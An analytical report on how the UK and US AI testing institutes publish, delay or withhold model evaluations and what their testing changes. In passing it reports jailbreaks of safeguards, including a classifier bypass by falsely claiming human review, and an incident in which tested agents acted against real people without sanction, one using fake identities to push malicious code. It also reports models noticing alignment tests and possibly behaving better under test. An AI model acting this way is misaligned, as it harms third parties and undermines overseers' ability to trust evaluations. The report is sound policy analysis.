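The *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 drew on tests of more than 30 systems over two years. The AI Security Institute combined most of its results and explained that it didn't intend to "benchmark or compare specific models or developers". Many of the charts plot results by model release date, so a well-informed reader could guess some of the names but not confirm them. The report doesn't name the two models that differed fortyfold in the effort needed to jailbreak them, so readers can't tell which developer improved its safeguards or connect the improvement to a government test.

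Neither report names the models tested, so readers can't tell how long after a model's release its results were published, or whether a developer released a model despite a bad result. Anonymity probably makes developers more willing to provide access, since a poor result won't embarrass them. It also lets the institute publish results that might otherwise stay private.

Anonymised reports are more useful to policymakers because they show where the technology as a whole is heading, but their findings can also be out of date. By February 2026, UK AISI had privately lowered the December report's estimate of the doubling time for cyber tasks from eight months to 4.7 months.

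### Whether the reports should come out sooner

Confidentiality is a good reason to delay a report until a model's launch, but not for longer. A report on an unannounced model would reveal a company's plans to its competitors, and developers that submit models voluntarily could stop doing so. After a launch, there may be little left to keep secret. OpenAI, for example, published UK AISI's scores for GPT-5.5 on the day it released the model.

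The institutes also need time to check their work. They had only limited access to o1 before its release and still called their findings preliminary 13 days afterwards. An early report can contain scores that later change, as GPT-5.5's did. But OpenAI published the early scores anyway, and a short note from UK AISI on the same day could have named the comparison models and warned that the scores might change. The two institutes don't always wait for final results. In July 2026 they published a "preliminary assessment" of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

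Security is a stronger argument for leaving details out than for publishing late. UK AISI keeps the details of its high-risk tasks secret to prevent misuse, and it withheld its biology findings on o1 altogether. The American institute published a summary of its own biology results for the same model, so the two institutes evidently set different limits on what to publish. A delay makes sense if a developer is still fixing a flaw that attackers could exploit. Even then, an institute can disclose that a jailbreak exists without explaining how it works, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.5.

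When a report is published late, users may start relying on a model before they know its weaknesses. Astra's customers waited up to 25 days for the advice about setting clear limits. The delay probably did little harm, because OpenAI's classifiers and monitoring were running in the public product. The advice was also still useful when it came out, since people use a model for months.

Companies that buy AI services can protect themselves by waiting a week or two before they sign a contract. Waiting doesn't protect organisations that attackers might target, because attackers could use GPT-5.5 from the day it was released. Earlier publication would have warned these organisations but given them little new to do. After testing Mythos Preview, UK AISI advised organisations to install security updates, control access and keep good logs, which they should already have been doing.

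Legislators have more reason to object to reports published after a release. Officials can see the results before a launch, but members of Parliament and Congress generally can't, so they can't question a minister or a company about a release while it could still change. A two-week delay makes little difference to passing a law, which takes far longer than any lag in the table. But the US government restricted Fable 5 and eased the restrictions within 19 days in June 2026. A report published four weeks after the launch would have been too late for Congress to use while the restrictions were in force.

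## Test results the public does not see

Both institutes publish reports on only a small share of the models they test. Since June 2026 the White House has reportedly told CAISI to stop reporting on leading models, and has refused to release the framework the government now uses to test them.

### Tests and reports

CAISI reported more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and UK AISI had tested more than 30 models by December 2025. The table compares these totals with the reports in which each institute named the model it assessed. Three of the reports were joint, so they appear in both columns.

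| | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 | More than 30 models by December 2025 |
| Named reports by then | Five: upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1, several DeepSeek models, Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Three: upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1, Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Named reports since then, up to early December 2026 | Three: GLM-5.2, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 | At least five: Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, Kimi K3, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra |

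CAISI's total counts evaluations, while UK AISI's counts models. CAISI may have evaluated the same model several times, for example once for hacking and once for biology. By December 2025, UK AISI had published named results for five models, including two older Claude models covered in its Opus 4.5 report. That is at most one in six of the models it had tested. CAISI had published results for about one in eight of its evaluations, if each report corresponds to one evaluation.

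Some counts of the public evaluations have been too low and others too high. Raconteur credited UK AISI with only two detailed evaluations in early 2026, which leaves out the Opus 4.5 report. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) described CAISI's forty-odd evaluations as a "public track record", although most of them never led to a public report.

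The unpublished results aren't necessarily alarming, since many may come from routine checks of similar versions of a model. Some also reached the public through system cards or UK AISI's anonymised reports. But only two of CAISI's eight reports are about American models, and both date from 2024. When the White House reportedly intervened in June 2026, CAISI hadn't published a report on an American model for nearly 18 months.

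### The instruction to stop publishing

On 9 June 2026, the day Anthropic released Fable 5, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out Trump's new executive order on early access to models. Gizmodo's summary of the Journal's account, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials responsible.

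The Journal linked the instruction to growing concern that people could use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Rivalry between agencies may also have contributed. Some officials thought the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The Journal called the order a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

The Journal expected CAISI to keep testing models internally, and within weeks CAISI was testing Fable 5's new safeguards and GPT-5.6. It has published no report on either, so the public has only the developers' accounts and press reports of what CAISI found during the most important government interventions so far.

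The evidence for the instruction comes from unnamed sources. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied it, telling the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. CAISI's later silence about American models is consistent with the instruction but doesn't prove it, because CAISI was also silent about them before June.

Republican senator Ted Budd responded to the reports by writing to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on 30 June. He argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He supported a role for the NSA in testing and asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible".

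### What CAISI has published since June

NIST lists three CAISI model assessments since the reported instruction, all of Chinese models, along with guidance on handling incidents during AI training and testing and a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people do a task. The Associated Press's statement in November that CAISI "has stopped publishing its research" is therefore too broad. The list shows no new report on a named American model, but it may be incomplete, since it doesn't seem to include CAISI's 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking.

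The exception for Chinese models exists because Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of frontier models from China, as NIST noted when it released the DeepSeek evaluation. The pause seems to cover only American models, which leaves customers with an official account of the weaknesses of Chinese products but not of the American ones they might buy instead.

CAISI still uses American models for comparison. NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report dated 8 July, found that the Chinese model was similar to GPT-5.2 in overall ability and to Claude Opus 4.6 in hacking ability. Both American models were at least four months old by then.

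The two institutes were more guarded about the newest models in their joint assessment of Kimi K3, which they released on 23 July and updated on 12 August. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares Kimi K3 with "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" without naming them. On ExploitBench, which tests how well models turn known software flaws into attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and the unnamed American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

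The assessment leaves out the models' names, but this hid little. It reports that one of the best models completed The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated corporate network, in seven of ten attempts. OpenAI had published the same score for GPT-5.6 Sol two weeks earlier.

### The unpublished framework

Forlini (2026) reported on 4 August, in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, that the White House said it had finished its voluntary testing framework by the 1 August deadline but had no plans to publish it. Officials went through the proposal on 4 August with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to publish "baffling" and objected to governing such an important technology with rules that are secret and voluntary.

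Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request federal records, and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's case. The group supports rigorous testing but argues that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release products, and which customers can have them, with no oversight from Congress or the public. It cites the administration's past retaliation against AI companies as a reason not to trust it to act fairly in secret.

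The lawsuit quickly produced documents, but nearly all of the 132 pages that the White House science office had handed over by mid-September were blacked out. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found little in them beyond the names of two officials involved. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request, and the two sides reached an agreement. The administration still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

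The refusal came in a letter of 30 October, with an index describing each document. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the government found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld all of them:

| Record | Length | Grounds for withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 pages | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and protection of internal deliberations and legal advice |
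| Draft executive order with discussion of legal authority, 24 May | 7 pages | Protection of internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies about approved partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 pages | National security, the 2015 law, and confidential business information |

The government's case is easiest to accept for the third group. It says the names come from confidential customer lists, which a developer would reasonably want to keep from competitors. It makes no such claim about the framework, which it withholds mainly on national security grounds. If an exact threshold for dangerous hacking ability were released, a hostile government might learn what American agencies can measure. But the framework probably also contains ordinary procedural rules, such as who makes a decision and how long it takes. The government says it can't reasonably separate any part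 of the framework for release, and no court had ruled on that claim by early November.

The index describes the 28 messages as identifying partners "cleared for pre-release access". They begin on 25 June, the day before OpenAI opened its limited preview of GPT-5.6. The index doesn't name the models, but the wording and dates fit Sam Altman's account of the June restrictions, in which officials approved customers one by one, better than they fit the White House's statement in July that it neither required nor granted permission.

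Even if Protect Democracy won completely, the public wouldn't learn what testers found, because the group asked for the rules and not the results. The rules would help outsiders work out what effect a result was meant to have, such as whether a high score automatically limits who gets a model.

### Proposals from the Federation of American Scientists

In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticised the classified part of the system. The NSA director helps set the standard for a "covered frontier model" and also decides which models meet it. The federation objects that nobody outside has both the expertise and the authority to catch a mistake, and that the government has published no criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who get models early.

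It makes two proposals. First, the Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess models independently. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. Second, NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners after consulting the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency.

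The second proposal would do more for the public, and officials could publish criteria without revealing any company's customer list. The first would add a check on errors, but it would take some time and money, and the assessors could still work in secret. Because the government funds them, they would be less independent of it than of developers.

### CAISI's independence

On 8 November the Associated Press reported that officials had recently asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office. The account, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relies on two unnamed former officials who knew about the discussions. The White House didn't answer specific questions about CAISI.

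Critics told the Associated Press they feared the White House might alter or mute findings to please the AI industry. Others thought closer ties to the president could bring CAISI more attention and money. Both could happen, since a better-funded institute can run more tests but have less freedom to report the results. Nobody has produced evidence that officials changed a CAISI result.

Frequent changes of director make CAISI more vulnerable to pressure. In the spring, Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, lost the job after four days, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

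The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, has also removed a ban on political interference from its scientific integrity policy. *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* (Wang, 2026) links the change to a dispute about the Census Bureau, not to AI. The change may still leave CAISI's scientists with less protection if an official asks them to soften a finding.

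Secrecy makes these concerns harder to settle. If CAISI published its findings, other testers could check whether its results looked unusually mild. At present, outsiders couldn't tell whether CAISI had toned down a finding or the model was harmless.

### What an institute could safely publish

The two governments that assessed Kimi K3 disclosed its test results without giving information that would help someone carry out an attack. The institutes reported that the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated network attack and finished the attack once in ten attempts. On ExploitBench, it never gained full control of a target in 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. The institutes also explained the limits of their tests, such as the lack of active defenders in the simulated network.

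They even disclosed that Kimi K3's safeguards had failed to stop it from attempting attacks. An attacker can learn from this that the model will comply, but its developer was about to let anyone download it. As NIST (2026) points out about GLM-5.2, people who run such a model on their own computers can get around its safeguards anyway. Disclosing a similar failure in a model that runs only on its developer's computers would be riskier before the developer had fixed the problem.

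A reasonable division for American models might look like this:

| Part of a finding | Publish? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Test dates, version tested and access given | Yes, after launch | Attackers can't use them |
| Hacking scores with error margins | Yes | Developers already publish similar scores |
| Results on biological and chemical weapons | In general terms | Exact scores could help someone choose a model |
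| Existence of a jailbreak and the time needed to find it | Yes, normally after a fix | An earlier report could encourage attackers to look for it |
| Type of repair and result of a retest | Yes, once the repair works | Readers learn whether the test improved the safeguards |
| Prompts, attack code and details of gaps in filters | No | Attackers could reuse them |
| Private test questions | No | Developers could train models to pass |

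Company confidentiality is a better explanation than classification for why CAISI publishes so little of this. CAISI depends on voluntary access, and NIST describes CAISI's role as leading "unclassified evaluations". But OpenAI has itself published UK AISI's scores and disclosed that there was an unconfirmed repair, so developers can evidently tolerate more disclosure than CAISI now offers.

If an institute reported only successful repairs, attackers could guess that an unreported repair had failed. The institute could avoid this by publishing every result after a fixed period, such as 90 days, and withholding only the details of flaws that remained open. The developer would have time to make repairs, and the public would eventually learn if the developer had not made them.

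## Models released without prior UK testing

UK AISI usually tests the leading American models before release. If a developer releases a model on schedule without the test, that shows the test was not a condition of release. It shows less about how testing affects safeguards, because the model may include fixes prompted by earlier tests.

### Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, together with Fable 5.1, a version of the same model with stricter safeguards for general use. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to give UK AISI Mythos 5.1 for pre-release testing. According to eWeek, the newspaper's sources described concern in Whitehall and at the institute. ITPro reported that British officials saw a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. Semafor reported that some people in Britain feared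 that only Washington would get to review frontier models in future.

Anthropic gave no public reason for not submitting the model. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, quotes Anthropic's launch announcement, which described the model as available only to some US organisations. Anthropic added that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners in the US and abroad. These limits on customer access do not directly explain why a government tester did not receive the model.

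The Cabinet Office replied that UK AISI still collaborated closely with Anthropic. It also told ITPro that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra just the previous week, ahead of the model's release.

Jones and ITPro both describe Mythos 5.1 as the first model Anthropic released without prior testing by UK AISI. They overlook Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic had considered too small an advance to need new government tests. That reason applies less well to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic called its most capable model so far.

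Mythos 5.1 was released without a British test, and there is no sign that this delayed it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later, after UK AISI had tested it. In those tests, Astra sometimes attacked software projects without permission, though it isn't clear when OpenAI learned of this. UK AISI did not visibly affect either release date.

The Mythos 5.1 launch is weaker evidence about government testing in general, because CAISI or another US agency may have tested the model before release. Anthropic was coordinating access with American officials, and an American test could have been a condition of release even though a British one was not.

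### The American request to test first

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

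These officials were all anonymous, but they came from both governments, which had different interests, so the report is more credible than a leak from one side. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, also acknowledged that the institute had not had access to Anthropic's model.

The request could have caused Anthropic's decision only if it came before the launch on 1 September, and nobody has published its date. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that the White House gave the instruction in September and that it prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1, which is hard to reconcile with the launch date. The American official described a standing policy, which suggests that Anthropic already knew what the government wanted.

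A standing policy would not by itself explain why UK AISI was able to test two of the models. It tested GPT-6 Astra before release, perhaps because American agencies had already finished testing it. OpenAI had slowed that release in August to do more safety testing, which would have given those agencies time. eWeek points out that UK AISI had also been able to test Mythos 5, even though the US had restricted that model to selected American organisations.

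The administration may have changed its practice between the two Mythos models. It finished its voluntary testing framework by 1 August, after Mythos 5 came out and a month before Mythos 5.1. The executive order behind the framework allowed the government up to 30 days with a model before trusted partners received it. If officials treated UK AISI as one of those partners, it would have had to wait until the government's period with the model ended. Outsiders can't check this because the framework is unpublished.

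The request may also have affected Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September. Kelly links these models to the request, but neither company answered his questions. It isn't publicly known whether UK AISI tested any of the three before launch, so they can't yet count as further examples of release without UK testing.

### The July incident as a rival explanation

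Anthropic might instead have withheld Mythos 5.1 because of a serious incident at the UK AI Security Institute. On 28 July, the institute discovered that AI agents it was testing on a hacking exercise had acted against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions the institute catalogued. In the worst case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

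UK AISI partly blamed itself for the incident. It had given the agents open internet access and admitted that it had not reconsidered the risk of doing so quickly enough as models improved. It disclosed the incident in August, paused its riskiest cyber tests and announced on 1 October that it could resume most of its evaluation work.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 July | UK AISI discovers the incident |
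| 1 August | Deadline by which the White House says it finished its testing framework |
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 without a British test |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra after a British test |
| 24 September | Politico reports the American request |
| 1 October | UK AISI announces that it can resume most evaluation work |
| 11 October | The Telegraph reports that the White House has reversed the request |

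The dates fit this explanation fairly well. One of Anthropic's models had just misbehaved while the institute was testing it, and Anthropic might not have wanted to supply a stronger one until the institute had made its tests safer. Anthropic also paused some external cyber evaluations after the incident, according to eWeek.

But the incident doesn't explain why UK AISI received nothing before the launch. The institute had paused only its riskiest cyber tests, so it could still have tested for other risks, such as the model sabotaging safety research. OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra, even though its GPT-5.6 Sol had taken the other two unsanctioned actions in July. Anthropic's own pause was also partial, because private companies attacked Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards for the system card.

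The American request is the better explanation because officials in both countries confirmed it, and nobody involved has publicly given the incident as the reason. It also fits Anthropic's statement that it was working with the US government to extend access. The incident may still have contributed, for example by making Anthropic less inclined to argue with the US government on the institute's behalf.

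Neither explanation fully accounts for Fable 5.1, which went on general sale the same day. Once the public could use it, withholding its safeguards from British testers would have kept little secret. The press reports are about Mythos 5.1 and don't settle whether UK AISI saw Fable 5.1 before launch.

### The return of access

On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its request. According to Butcher, the change covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and followed lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic didn't immediately respond to questions from Reuters (Rozen, 2026, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models, Telegraph says*).

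Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days. That is exactly the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, so the figure probably reflects when the public heard about the interruption, not how long it lasted. Forty days before the Telegraph's report, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without a British test.

UK AISI itself provided better evidence that access had returned. In December, it published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, the possibility that it was in an alignment test. The institute couldn't have bought access to a pre-release version as a customer, so Anthropic must have resumed giving it special access. The result doesn't show how long before the launch UK AISI received the model, or whether Anthropic changed anything because of it.

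It is also unclear whether UK AISI ever received Mythos 5.1. In September, neither Anthropic nor UK AISI would say whether the institute would get the model later. By late October, both had compared Mythos 5 with newer models and found it the most aggressive model they had tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

The terms of the restored access are not public. American agencies may still test first but finish sooner. The White House could make the same request again, and UK AISI has no legal power to insist on access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can no longer take early access for granted.

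### The system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1

The clearest difference in the joint system card is in the outside attacks on the safeguards. Anthropic's June card had reported UK AISI's partial jailbreak of Fable 5. In the September card, Anthropic describes attacks on Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards only by private companies:

| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests | No universal jailbreak and no complete attack using Fable 5.1 alone. Four attacks worked with help from a weaker model |
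| 10a Labs | More than 6,700 prompts | Nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon |
| Gray Swan | An automated attacker, tried on 24 software flaws and 200 questions | No working attack on the software. Useful answers to two questions, both with legitimate as well as harmful uses |

These results are much more reassuring than the June ones, but that may be partly because the testers changed. UK AISI had succeeded against GPT-5 where OpenAI's other outside testers largely failed. In Anthropic's automated attacks, Fable 5.1 proved "comparably robust" to Fable 5, which UK AISI had partly broken in hours. UK AISI could therefore probably have partly broken Fable 5.1 too, though nobody has published a test that would show whether it could.

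Anthropic says it found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. This is a narrow claim, because Anthropic's example of such a jailbreak scores high on all four measures in the rating scheme it proposed after the June restrictions. UK AISI's partial jailbreak of Fable 5 evidently didn't meet that standard, because Anthropic says the same about that model.

A British test would have been useful because Anthropic had changed some of the safeguards. Fable 5.1 lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5's filters blocked more often. Three months earlier, Amazon had triggered the US export controls by getting Fable 5 to identify vulnerabilities. Anthropic may have been right that the work is mostly defensive, but the public has no pre-launch UK AISI assessment of the changed safeguards.

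The missing test probably mattered less for biological misuse. Anthropic deployed Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5, and government testers had attacked earlier versions of the company's biological filters in 2025. Users of the untested model could therefore still have benefited from fixes prompted by those tests.

Anthropic also did some of the relevant testing itself. In its simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5, according to eWeek. Anthropic cautioned that these figures don't predict real-world behaviour. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and UK AISI later disagreed about why newer models did better. The improvement may have come from better training, or the models may have detected that they were being tested. A second tester is valuable here because a company that trained a model to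 behave better will be inclined to credit the training.

The card's general section on external testing doesn't mention UK AISI's absence. Readers could have learned of it only by comparing the card with June's or waiting for the Financial Times to report it. Anthropic didn't link the card's higher risk rating to the lack of UK AISI testing.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google had released a leading model without prior British testing more than a year earlier, and in that case there was no American request to explain the lack of testing. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and told Time magazine that it had shared the model with UK AISI only after that date. The institute's findings therefore came too late to affect the launch, though they could have improved the model's later safeguards.

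In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI UK, accusing Google of breaking the safety commitments that it and other AI companies had made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, underwent rigorous checks by UK AISI and other outside testers. Those checks could have taken place after release, so Google didn't answer the objection that the government had seen the model too late.

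The parliamentarians had a stronger case on disclosure than on testing. Under the Seoul commitments, companies agreed to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders took part in assessing risks, so the commitments didn't oblige Google to wait for UK AISI to test its model before release. But Google didn't publish a detailed account of its safety tests until more than a month after the launch. In it, Google mentioned outside testers but didn't say whether any worked for a government.

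## Judging what confidential testing changed

When a developer releases a model without a government test, nobody can be sure what the test would have found. If a test does take place, outsiders may learn what the developer repaired but not what it would have repaired anyway, so they cannot tell which repairs resulted from the test.

### Fixes with and without a test

For a single flaw, a test's counterfactual influence is the chance that the developer fixes the flaw by release with the test, minus the chance without it. If the developer was certain to fix the flaw by release anyway, the influence is zero, even if a government tester reported it first. Adding up the influence on every flaw gives the expected number of extra fixes from the test.

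Here is an invented example. An institute finds 12 flaws in a new model, and the developer fixes 90% of them by release, or 10.8 on average over many such cases. The value of the test depends on how many the developer would have fixed without it:

| | Developer would have fixed 30% anyway | Developer would have fixed 80% anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes with the test | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| Fixes without the test | 3.6 | 9.6 |
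| Extra fixes because of the test | 7.2 | 1.2 |

In both cases, the developer could truthfully report publicly that government testers found 12 flaws and that it fixed nearly all of them, even though the test achieved six times as much in the first case.

The gap between the two cases is mostly about whether somebody else would have found the flaws. Suppose the developer fixes 90% of the flaws it learns about in time, whoever reports them. Then the 30% figure means that other people would have found a third of the 12 flaws before release, and the 80% figure means they would have found eight-ninths of them. (This ignores flaws that disappear by luck when engineers change something else.)

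Public accounts at best give the number of flaws fixed after government testing, and never the number that would have been fixed without it. OpenAI said it had patched all seven of UK AISI's universal attacks before it launched ChatGPT Agent. For the larger set of more than a dozen reports, OpenAI writes only that "some of these" led to each kind of fix, so readers can't tell how many reports led to fixes. It also doesn't estimate how many of the flaws its own staff would have found.

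Cavanaugh and Camilleri call UK AISI "highly effective" partly on the basis of the same kind of count. They may be right, but the invented example shows why the count doesn't establish it.

The definition counts a trivial flaw and a disastrous one equally, so a test that adds only one fix might still be well worth having. The result also depends on the cut-off date. CAISI probably found its two flaws in ChatGPT Agent after the launch, so by this definition it had no influence on them by release, although users were safer once OpenAI fixed them. A later cut-off, such as 30 days after launch, could include such fixes. Influence can also be negative, for example if engineers spend the last week before a launch on the institute's reports and neglect a worse flaw they had found themselves.

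### The argument that testing mattered

The case for a large influence goes like this:

1. Government testers have expertise and access that other testers lack.
2. They therefore find flaws that others miss.
3. Developers fix these flaws before release.
4. The developers, who know most about it, say that the testing improved their safeguards.
5. So models came out safer than they would have otherwise.

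The first premise is partly true. Anthropic says governments have "unique capabilities", especially in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling (working out how an attacker would proceed). Their access to the models is less special, because developers decide who gets it.

A private tester has had deeper access to a developer than either institute is publicly known to have had. In March 2026, an employee of the evaluator METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). A developer could presumably give a private tester everything it gives UK AISI, but it couldn't supply secret intelligence about what hostile states and terrorists are trying to do. Access to that intelligence might be the governments' most distinctive advantage, though neither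 company's post attributes the discovery of a particular flaw to it.

The second premise is well supported for a few flaws. UK AISI was the only outside tester to get past every layer of GPT-5's safeguards without making the model's answers worse. The METR exercise also found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, so outsiders can find things that developers miss. But METR isn't a government body, and neither is Amazon, whose researchers found the jailbreak that led to the Fable 5 restrictions. These cases are therefore better evidence for the value of outside testing in general than for government testing in particular.

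The third premise is the weakest. OpenAI released GPT-5 while a patch was still under way, and GPT-5.5 with a repair that UK AISI couldn't check. Anthropic reported no repair to Fable 5 by launch. If the developer doesn't fix a flaw in time, the institute that found it has had no influence by release, even if nobody else would have found the flaw.

On the fourth premise, developers are well placed to know what they would have missed, but they word their claims cautiously. OpenAI says that outside experts help it spot issues it "might otherwise miss", a general remark that doesn't identify the issues. Anthropic's statement that one discovery prompted it to restructure its safeguards is much stronger because it ties a finding to a decision, but it covers only one redesign.

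The conclusion therefore holds for some flaws, but public evidence doesn't show whether these are most of the flaws the institutes reported or only a few memorable ones.

### The argument that testing mattered little

A sceptic can argue as follows:

1. Developers and private testers look for the same flaws, so they would have found most of them.
2. Serious findings would sometimes delay a release, and there are few known delays.
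3. Praise for government testers costs a developer nothing, so it isn't evidence.
4. So the tests changed little.

Models also get a lot of testing outside government. OpenAI reports more than 5,000 hours of testing on its biological safeguards, and Anthropic runs public bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. But two groups can look for the same kind of flaw and find different ones. Anthropic says that bug bounties produce many varied reports, while specialist teams can uncover complex, subtle attacks. If that's right, government and other testers find many of the same easy flaws but few of the same hard ones. UK AISI's bypass of GPT-5's safeguards fits this pattern.

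The sceptic could reply that most reported flaws are probably easy ones. That may well be true, and it would mean few extra fixes in total. The small number would matter less for safety, because the hard flaws include universal jailbreaks, which developers most want to close.

No developer has publicly said that a government finding made it delay a model. The companies' own tests explain both Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra. However, the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) states that the work of the UK's AI Security Institute "helps companies make risk-aware deployment decisions". The institute also says that its access lets it support developers' "safety-related decisions", but neither it nor the factsheet names a specific decision.

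Testing may have led to many repairs even though it has delayed few releases. OpenAI says it fixed the two flaws CAISI found within one business day, which is too fast to hold up a launch. UK AISI tests in rounds, which spreads the repairs over weeks, so many of them are finished before the launch date. The lack of delays is good evidence that findings seldom change when a model comes out, but it reveals little about the state of the safeguards on that day.

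The third premise is true of vague praise, since a company can thank its testers whatever they found, but it is false of some details. Anthropic admitted that an attacker could get past its early classifiers entirely by falsely claiming that a human had reviewed the material. A company gains less from such an admission than from thanking its testers. Admissions like this make the rest of the account more believable, though the company still chose which ones to publish.

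The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. The first, about safeguards, is fairly convincing for flaws that are hard to find, and the second is strongest on release dates. Government testing could have led to fixes for some dangerous flaws and still have rarely changed a release date. The two sides mainly disagree about how many of the flaws the institutes found were hard to find, which neither can settle from public documents.

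### What silence proves

Often there is no public sign that a test changed anything. How strongly this suggests that nothing changed depends on how often a real change would become public.

Suppose you start out thinking there is a 30% chance that a particular test changed a release in some way. Suppose also that a real change would leave no public trace 70% of the time. Now imagine 100 such tests:

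- In 30 of them the test changed the release. In 21 of these (70% of 30) the public hears nothing.
- In the other 70 the test changed nothing, so there is no change to hear about.

The public hears nothing in 91 cases, and the test changed the release in 21 of those. So the chance that a silent test made a difference is 21 ÷ 91, or about 23%. Written as a single calculation:

(0.30 × 0.70) ÷ (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.70 × 1) = 0.21 ÷ 0.91 ≈ 0.23

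Silence has lowered the estimate from 30% to 23%, which isn't much. The result depends heavily on the second assumption:

| Chance that a real change leaves no public trace | Estimate after silence, starting from 30% |
|---|---|
| 20% | 8% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 70% | 23% |
| 90% | 28% |

Nobody knows the true figure, but there are reasons to think it is high. In January 2026 an MP or peer asked whether UK AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release, as it had with Google's Gemini 3. Narayan, the AI minister, answered that the government "does not give a running commentary" on which models it tests or can access, because of commercial and security sensitivities. If officials won't confirm that a test took place, their silence about results means very little. In the US, the White House has reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing on leading models.

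When a developer usually reports the repairs it makes after testing, not mentioning any is stronger evidence that it made none. OpenAI has repeatedly reported repairs after UK AISI's attacks on its safeguards. If a future system card described such an attack in detail but mentioned no repair, readers would have better reason to suspect that OpenAI hadn't made one.

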